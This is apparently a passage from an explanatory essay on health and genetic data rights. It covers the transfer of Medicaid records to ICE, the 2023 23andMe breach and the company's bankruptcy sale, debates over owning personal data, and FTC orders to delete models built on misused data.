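Medicaid is one of several sources of data for immigration enforcement. Fox News reported in 2025 that a judge had initially refused to stop the IRS from sharing immigrants' data with ICE. The government also demanded data on people who receive food aid and threatened to withhold funds from states that refused, until the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order in September 2025. An executive order in March 2025 had told agencies to remove "silos" between their databases to find waste and fraud. CMS cited the order as one basis for sharing Medicaid data with ICE, although finding people to deport is a different aim.

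The EFF, a digital rights group, had warned that the administration was merging government data into one searchable system with Palantir's help, and it took the reports on ELITE as confirmation. 404 Media described a narrower system, a tool for one agency that draws on data from several others. But the difference matters little to someone whose address is in it. Each agency collected the address for its own reasons, and in practice the person could keep it from the others only by not applying for help.

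### Whether patients are staying away

The states argued that this was already happening. They supported their July 2025 request for an injunction with 27 written declarations, mostly from Medicaid officials and health care providers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, the declarations describe widespread fear, immigrants leaving Medicaid, and less use of emergency and preventive care. Chhabria found that the evidence showed a threat of serious disruption to the programme.

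The witnesses' statements were enough for an injunction, but they do not measure how many people stayed away. The witnesses were not a random sample, and many worked for the states that were suing. They wrote about a month after the transfer, too early for enrolment figures to show much. Immigration raids were also increasing at the time, and a patient afraid of meeting officers on the way to a clinic would stay at home whether or not ICE had her address.

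There is better evidence on the effects of a 2019 rule under which using public benefits could count against someone applying for a green card. The National Health Law Program (2025) cites a 2020 Migration Policy Institute analysis of census data, which found a steep decline in benefit use among immigrant families. That makes a similar reaction to the Medicaid transfers plausible. But the rule penalised people for using benefits, whereas the transfers expose an address that CMS may already have. Leaving Medicaid would not remove that address from CMS's records, though it would keep a new address out of them.

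Overall enrolment figures could easily hide the effect. If a state had a million people on Medicaid, including 30,000 immigrants without legal status, and a tenth of those immigrants left, total enrolment would fall by only 0.3%. The number of people losing cover could still be large. The Economic Policy Institute counts about 1.6 million affected people in California alone, so if one in twenty dropped out, 80,000 would lose their cover.

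Researchers could use the injunction to separate the causes of any fall in immigrants' enrolment by comparing the 22 protected states with the others. If enrolment fell further in the unprotected states, the data sharing would be a likely reason. An equal fall would be harder to interpret, because patients may not know which states the order covers. Those states drafted a notice in early 2026 to tell patients who was safe, including refugees and visa holders, but the government would not confirm that it was accurate.

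### Whether purpose limitation would have helped

CMS collected addresses to run a health programme, and ICE wants to use them to arrest people. This reuse would almost certainly fail the GDPR's compatibility test, since the purposes are unrelated and the consequences for the person are severe. It is a much clearer case than Foresight.

But the GDPR also lets a national law authorise an incompatible use, if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect interests such as public security. A US law passed 13 years before Medicaid existed already required agencies to hand over addresses. That law would have overridden a general rule against reuse, unless Congress had written an exception for health records.

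Purpose limitation could still have narrowed the transfer. A court applying the GDPR would ask whether ICE needed the data of people it had no grounds to deport, and would probably reject a transfer of everyone's records. Chhabria reached much the same result by applying the requirement that agencies give reasons, but only after the first transfer. Neither approach deals well with copies, because a rule about use depends on someone knowing where the data is, as with the files that researchers had downloaded from UK Biobank.

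Patients' addresses are safer if the federal government never receives them. CMS said in its notice that states have to report only patients whose care the federal government helps fund, and that they had sent records of other patients voluntarily. A state that insures immigrants with its own money can withhold those records. It can't withhold the record of a woman who gives birth in an emergency ward at federal expense, because the hospital's claim for payment creates that record.

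## 23andMe and the ownership of genetic data

Customers of 23andMe, a Californian company that sells DNA tests, had more control over their data than Medicaid patients, who could not stop one agency from giving their addresses to another. The customers could delete their data, but they could not veto its sale. In 2023 a hacker copied information about nearly 7 million of them. In 2025 the company went bankrupt and sold the genetic data of about 13 million people to a non-profit run by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. The sale forced a court to consider what rights people have in data about their own bodies.

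### DNA tests, drug research and machine learning

Customers post a saliva sample and receive reports on their ancestry and their susceptibility to certain illnesses. More than 80% have also agreed to take part in medical research, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* in which Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale. 23andMe gives researchers de-identified data, but removing names protects a genome even less than it protects a hospital record, because the DNA itself can identify someone.

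Researchers use the data to compare the DNA of people who have an illness with that of people who don't. If a genetic variant is more common among the patients, it may point to a gene that a drug could act on. A bigger database lets them detect rarer variants and weaker effects. In 2018 the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe and became its exclusive partner for several years in the search for drug targets.

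23andMe also trained models on its customers' data. In *Ancestry Composition* (2014), Durand and colleagues at the company describe software that divides a genome into short stretches. A classifier trained on people of known origin assigns each stretch to a population, and a second model corrects assignments that fit badly with those of neighbouring stretches. Much of the training data came from customers who reported that all four grandparents were born in the same country. A diabetes report launched in 2019 adds up the small effects of more than 1,000 genetic variants. The company estimated these effects using data from about 2.5 million customers who had agreed to research. These are small models by current standards, and AI played no known part in the breach or the sale.

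### How 14,000 accounts exposed nearly 7 million people

Between April and September 2023 the hacker tried to log in to 23andMe with usernames and passwords stolen from other websites, a method called credential stuffing, which works when people reuse their passwords. Some of the stolen logins came from an earlier breach at MyHeritage, a genealogy site that had partnered with 23andMe. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe* (2026), the hacker got into about 14,000 accounts. The hacker then used DNA Relatives, a feature that lets customers find and contact people who share some of their DNA. A coding error in the feature allowed doctored queries, and the hacker collected data on about 490 people for every account breached.

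The data included ancestry reports and the percentage of DNA that people shared with possible relatives. The hacker offered data on a million customers for sale, advertising that they were Jewish or of Asian American and Pacific Islander descent.

23andMe had missed several warnings. The ICO's *23andMe penalty notice* lists credential stuffing attacks in 2019 and 2020 and a spike in logins in July 2023. California alleges that the company began investigating only after the hacker demanded a ransom, and that it paid the ransom while telling the public there had been no security incident within its systems. The state settled before a trial, so no court has tested these allegations.

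23andMe blamed customers for reusing passwords. Reused passwords let the hacker into 14,000 accounts, but the owners of those accounts made up only 0.2% of the people affected. The others had their data exposed because somebody else, often a distant relative they had never met, had reused a password. Multi-factor authentication, which the company made compulsory after the breach, would have stopped most of these logins.

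The company has since reached settlements with most of those who made claims against it.

| Claimant | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|
| UK data protection regulator | £2.31 million fine | Imposed in June 2025 |
| Canadian customers | $3.25 million | Final approval by February 2026 |
| US customers | $46.75 million, including $14.29 million already paid | Approved in July 2026 |
| 42 attorneys general | $18 million | Announced in July 2026 |
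| California | $6 million | Announced in October 2026, subject to court approval |

The ICO's *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users' genetic data* (2025) reports that the breach affected 155,592 UK residents. The regulator had proposed a fine of £4.59 million but took account of the company's finances, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulator fines 23andMe over massive genetic data breach*. The company's bankruptcy also limited what American states could recover, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026). Pennsylvania's share of $491,902, about $2.56 per affected resident, goes to the state. US customers could get money from a separate settlement only if they claimed by 17 February 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *AG Sunday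 Announces $18 Million National Settlement with 23andMe*.

### The auction and the privacy ombudsman

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, citing the breach, competition and falling demand for DNA tests. Seven bidders took part in a three-day auction in May, which opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with a bid of $256 million. Wojcicki's new non-profit, TTAM Research Institute, had bid $146 million in the auction but later offered $305 million. The court then allowed a final round, in which Regeneron did not raise its bid.

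The main creditors were customers whose data the company had failed to protect in the breach. Their compensation came partly from the sale of customers' data, because apart from some insurance there was no other obvious source of money.

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mostly on privacy grounds. TTAM promised to always let customers delete their data and withdraw from research, to keep personal information from insurance companies, and to follow privacy laws from which it might be exempt as a non-profit. Many states settled or dropped their objections, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose the sale.

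The court also heard from Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis. He was the consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert appointed under US bankruptcy law for some sales of personal data. In a report of more than 200 pages, he concluded that a typical customer was highly unlikely to have understood that they were agreeing to a sale of their data in bankruptcy. The company had updated its privacy statement 22 times since 2007, and many customers rarely logged in. Richards recommended that 23andMe obtain each customer's separate consent before the transfer. His second option was to let the buyer hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed. The least protective option was to notify customers of the sale and of their right to delete their data.

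*23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, criticised the report. It argued that a buyer that takes over a company and keeps its promises is not breaking them, and that a sale in bankruptcy is no more dangerous than an ordinary merger, which might well have gone ahead without fresh consent. This is a good argument for treating the two alike, but it does not show that customers understood that either could happen.

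Walsh refused to require consent, for three reasons. Customers would be dealing with the same business, staff and privacy policy as before, so the effect on them was small. The buyer might also withdraw, since the customers in California and Texas alone equalled about three years of growth. And the parties could avoid the requirement by reorganising 23andMe under TTAM's ownership, which would need no consent but would cost perhaps $20 million and remove the extra privacy promises.

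The first reason is strong for a buyer that planned to run the same service, but would have been weaker for a drug company. The second is uncomfortable because it suggests that the price depended partly on data from people who would never have answered a request for consent.

The federal appeals court refused to halt the sale, which closed in July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*. BNN Bloomberg's *California settles 23andMe data breach claims for US$6M* (2026) reports that California then lost an appeal in the district court and dropped further appeals as part of its $6 million settlement. The buyer now calls itself the 23andMe Research Institute.

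### What customers and the company each owned

Under the terms of service, customers' genetic information remained theirs, subject to rights that the company kept, but they gained no rights in products developed from it. Every version of the privacy statement since 2007 had warned that the company might sell personal information as part of a sale of its assets. Other pages on the website told customers that they controlled their data. Walsh held that the formal policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing was the one that counted. He acknowledged that a failing company could rewrite its policy just before filing, but thought the damage would be limited because other laws would still apply.

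Those laws include the genetic privacy laws of the five states, which require a testing company to get separate, express consent before it transfers genetic data to another person or, in California's case, to a third party. 23andMe avoided this requirement by moving the data to a new subsidiary, then selling the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh decided that a company's own subsidiary did not count as another person or third party here, because otherwise the company would need millions of consents to reorganise itself. The sale of the subsidiary needed no consent because the state laws do not restrict who may own a testing company.

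California's lawyer told the court that everyone knew this was a sale of DNA to a third party, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Under Walsh's reading, any buyer willing to purchase the whole business can easily avoid the consent rule. But he thought a testing company would still need consent to move data into an affiliate that markets drugs.

Texas had the most promising law for advocates of data ownership. It gives people a property right in their DNA sample and test results, with "exclusive control" over their use and disclosure. Texas argued that 23andMe therefore needed each Texan's agreement. Judge Walsh replied that the company was selling only its own interest, so customers would still own whatever they had owned before the sale. He also held that people exercise control by acting, for example by deleting an account, and that their silence did not oblige the company to ask. The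 property right therefore gave Texans little in this sale that other customers lacked.

Bankruptcy law did not make the company the outright owner either. 23andMe argued that if its privacy policy allowed a sale, federal bankruptcy law let it ignore the states' restrictions. Walsh rejected this because a bankrupt company generally has no greater right to sell something than it had before bankruptcy. He gave the example of a video service selling its subscribers' viewing histories despite a state law against it.

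The best-known American precedent on ownership of human tissue is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). Doctors at the university's Los Angeles hospital removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. His doctor used cells from it to develop a cell line, a population that keeps multiplying in the laboratory, and the university patented it. Moore claimed that the doctor and the university had taken his property. California's Supreme Court held that he could sue over his doctor's failure to disclose his research and financial interests, but not for taking his cells. The majority thought the patented cell line was different from the cells in Moore's body, and feared that ownership claims would expose innocent researchers to lawsuits over any sample they used.

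One judge, Allen Broussard, pointed out in a separate opinion that if a thief had taken the cells from the laboratory, the university could surely have sued for their return. The ruling therefore established only that Moore did not own his cells once they had left his body, not that nobody could own them. The 23andMe decision is similar in that customers had rights against the company, but the company still had an asset it could sell for $305 million.

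### European rights without ownership

EU law gives people rights over their personal data, whoever holds it, without settling who owns it. Under the GDPR, a European customer of a DNA testing company can object to the use of their data, seek its erasure, demand a copy and move it to another service. These rights belong to the person the data describes and cannot be sold. A contract clause giving up the customer's right to withdraw consent would have no effect.

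The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, takes a similar approach to connected products such as cars and smartwatches. Users can obtain the data a product generates and have the manufacturer pass it to another company. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it uses the product's non-personal data. A saliva kit isn't a connected product, so DNA customers would rely on the GDPR.

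In 2017 the European Commission asked for views on a form of data ownership, an exclusive right for whoever produces data from machines, then abandoned the idea. An exclusive owner can stop everyone else from using the data, but several people often have good reasons to use it. For example, a car's driver, its manufacturer and an independent mechanic may all need its fault records. Ownership of personal data is more difficult still, because the EU treats the protection of that data as a fundamental right, which people hold regardless of what they have signed or sold.

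Giving customers rights over their data, but not ownership of it, would not necessarily have stopped a sale like 23andMe's. Germany's data protection authorities said in 2024 that a company selling customer records as assets needs customers' consent to include genetic and other special category data. But if an investor buys the company's shares, the company remains the data controller and generally doesn't need their consent. European customers would still keep their rights against the company under its new owner.

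### The argument for owning personal data

Supporters of data ownership want people to have something stronger than a form to object with. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Privacy as Property* (2002) that people take property seriously, and that anyone who wants it has to negotiate first. The argument has four premises:

1. Data about people is valuable.
2. The people it describes have a better claim to that value than the companies that collect it.
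3. Ownership, meaning the right to exclude others and to sell, is the best way to protect such a claim.
4. Owners would have enough bargaining power to refuse or to get a fair price.

If all four are true, people should own the data about them. The auction is good evidence for the first, but the others are harder to defend.

The second premise assumes that each piece of data describes one person. Anna shares about half her DNA with her brother Tom, so her test result reveals a good deal about him. If she alone owned it, she could sell information about Tom without asking him, but if they owned it jointly, he could stop her from learning her own risk of illness. The problem extends to distant relatives. *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (Erlich et al., 2018) estimated that a database covering 2% of a population could provide a third cousin or closer relative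 for nearly anyone in that population.

Critics of the third premise object that data can be copied without loss. Unlike the owner of a stolen bicycle, 23andMe's customers still had their genomes after the hacker copied them. Copyright weakens this objection, because it is also a kind of property in something that others can copy. A better objection is that copyright exists partly to encourage people to create, and this reason doesn't apply to genomes, which people have without any incentive.

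Ownership also lets people sign away what they own. A customer who consents to research under 23andMe's policy can later opt out, but one who had sold her data could not withdraw it. 23andMe's customers ticked a box accepting terms that the company did not require them to read, and the same box could have transferred ownership. In bankruptcy, the company would then have had a stronger claim to the data than it did. Some supporters of data ownership would restrict sales to address this problem. In *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data* (2004), the legal scholar Paul Schwartz proposes that limits on use should follow the data to each new buyer and that people should keep a right to leave. His proposal comes close to the rights Europeans already have.

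The fourth premise is doubtful because each customer's share of the sale price would have been small. 23andMe had more than 15 million customers, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). Dividing the $305 million price among them gives about $20 each, or $23 among the 13 million who remained by the sale hearing. Both figures overstate the value of the data, because the price also covered the brand, the staff's expertise and the rest of the business. No customer could have bargained for $20, since the database would have been worth almost exactly the same without her data. People with rare diseases would have more valuable data to sell, but they also have the most to lose if others learn about their DNA.

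Supporters of ownership can point to copyright, which has been worth far more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors about $3,000 a book over pirated copies in its collection. But that sum reflects the damages that US copyright law sets for each work, which can be far more than the price of a copy. Fixed damages like these give people bargaining power that ownership alone does not. Illinois also sets fixed damages for unlawful face scans, and people there can sue without having to own their face.

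### Labour, rights that cannot be sold, and collective control

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) proposes paying people for data as work. It argues that people who rate a chatbot's answers or tag photographs are helping to make a product and should be able to form unions to negotiate pay. The idea suits data that takes effort to produce. 23andMe's customers did some work when they answered questionnaires about their health, without which their DNA would have been much less useful for research. But they did no work to acquire their DNA, and a wage would not give their relatives any say over its use. Paying for data also puts more pressure to disclose it on people who need the money.

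Another view is that people should have rights over their data that they can neither sell nor lose, much as citizens cannot sell their votes. Such rights protect people from bad bargains and still apply after a change of owner. TTAM's promise to keep the deletion right is a contractual version. But these rights only work if people use them. About 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the sale hearing. That is a lot for an opt-out, but it took national news coverage and warnings from state governments. Walsh noted that some other customers might have wanted to leave but had lost their login details, ignored their email or died.

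A third approach gives control to a group. In a data trust, people hand their data, or their rights over it, to trustees who have a legal duty to act in their interests. *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes many trusts with different policies, so that people could choose between, for example, one that favours medical research and one that is more cautious. In a data cooperative, members make the rules themselves. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets members store health data and decide which studies may use it.

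Trusts and cooperatives give people more bargaining power than they have individually, because a buyer can do without one person's data more easily than a million people's. They also suit genetic data better than individual bargaining does, since trustees can consider both members and their relatives.

Richards, the ombudsman, also wanted the buyer to promise never to use the data against customers' best interests. Walsh called the idea creative but objected that it was unclear who would decide what the duty required, who could sue and which tribunal would hear the case. A trust would also have settled these questions, because the trustees decide and the members can take them to court. TTAM is not a trust of this kind. Wojcicki and her affiliates fund it, she is one of its three directors, and the privacy board it promised is advisory.

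A customer cooperative would face practical obstacles. If a tenth of 23andMe's 13 million customers had formed one to buy the company, each would have had to pay about $235, within weeks, for a business that was losing money. A cooperative would also have to pay for security, and UK Biobank's volunteers found out that good intentions do not guarantee it. People who never joined would still appear in their relatives' data.

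### Who owns what a model has learned

After a customer deletes their account, 23andMe's diabetes report still uses effects that the company estimated partly from that customer's DNA. Developers generally control trained models as trade secrets, and the people whose data was used for training have no share in them. The court took a similar view in *Moore*, where it treated the cell line as the product of the researchers' skill.

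Roman lawyers faced a similar problem when one man made wine from another's grapes. One school gave the wine to the owner of the grapes and the other to the maker. The emperor Justinian's compromise gave a product to the owner of the materials if it could be turned back into them, as a metal cup can be melted down. Otherwise it went to the maker, who might still have to pay for what he had used. A trained model is more like the wine than the cup, because nobody can separate out each person's contribution. On this analogy, the developer would keep the model but might owe compensation.

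In cases of wrongdoing, the FTC has ordered companies to delete models, algorithms and similar products as well as the data they came from.

| Year | Company | What the FTC objected to | What had to go besides the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | Collecting Facebook profiles through a deceptive quiz app | Algorithms and equations derived from the profiles |
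| 2021 | Everalbum, a photo app | Misleading users about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Face recognition models developed with users' pictures |
| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers | Collecting children's data without their parents' consent | Algorithms derived from the children's data |
| 2023 | Ring, a maker of doorbell cameras | Letting staff watch private videos and training algorithms on footage without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos that staff had unlawfully reviewed |
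| 2023 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Using face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Algorithms developed from the shoppers' images |

These deletion orders do not depend on anyone owning the data. The FTC has to establish that a company broke consumer protection law, and deletion prevents the company from keeping the benefit, whereas a fine might be smaller than the model's value. The orders also avoid the dispute over whether a model's weights contain personal data, because they depend on how the company obtained its training data.

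Orders to delete models can have limited effect. Everalbum said that by the time the FTC acted against it, it had already released a newer face recognition model that used none of the photographs at issue. Nearly all the companies agreed to the orders, so courts have had little opportunity to decide how far the FTC's power to issue them extends. Deletion is proportionate for a model built mainly on misused photographs, but deleting one trained on billions of pages because a few thousand were used unlawfully would destroy a great deal of legitimate work. A fairer order might require the developer to retrain without the data by a certain date, or to pay.

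Such an inquiry would probably not lead to the deletion of 23andMe's models, because the diabetes estimates came from customers who had agreed to research. The risk comes from new uses of the data. In 2023 the FTC accused another DNA testing company, 1Health, of widening the range of companies it could share data with and applying the change to existing customers without properly telling them or getting their consent. If the new 23andMe trained a model for a purpose its customers had never accepted, the FTC could bring a similar case and ask for the model's deletion. A single customer would be unlikely to get the same result, because removing one person from 2.5 million would barely change the estimates, making it hard to justify deleting the whole model.
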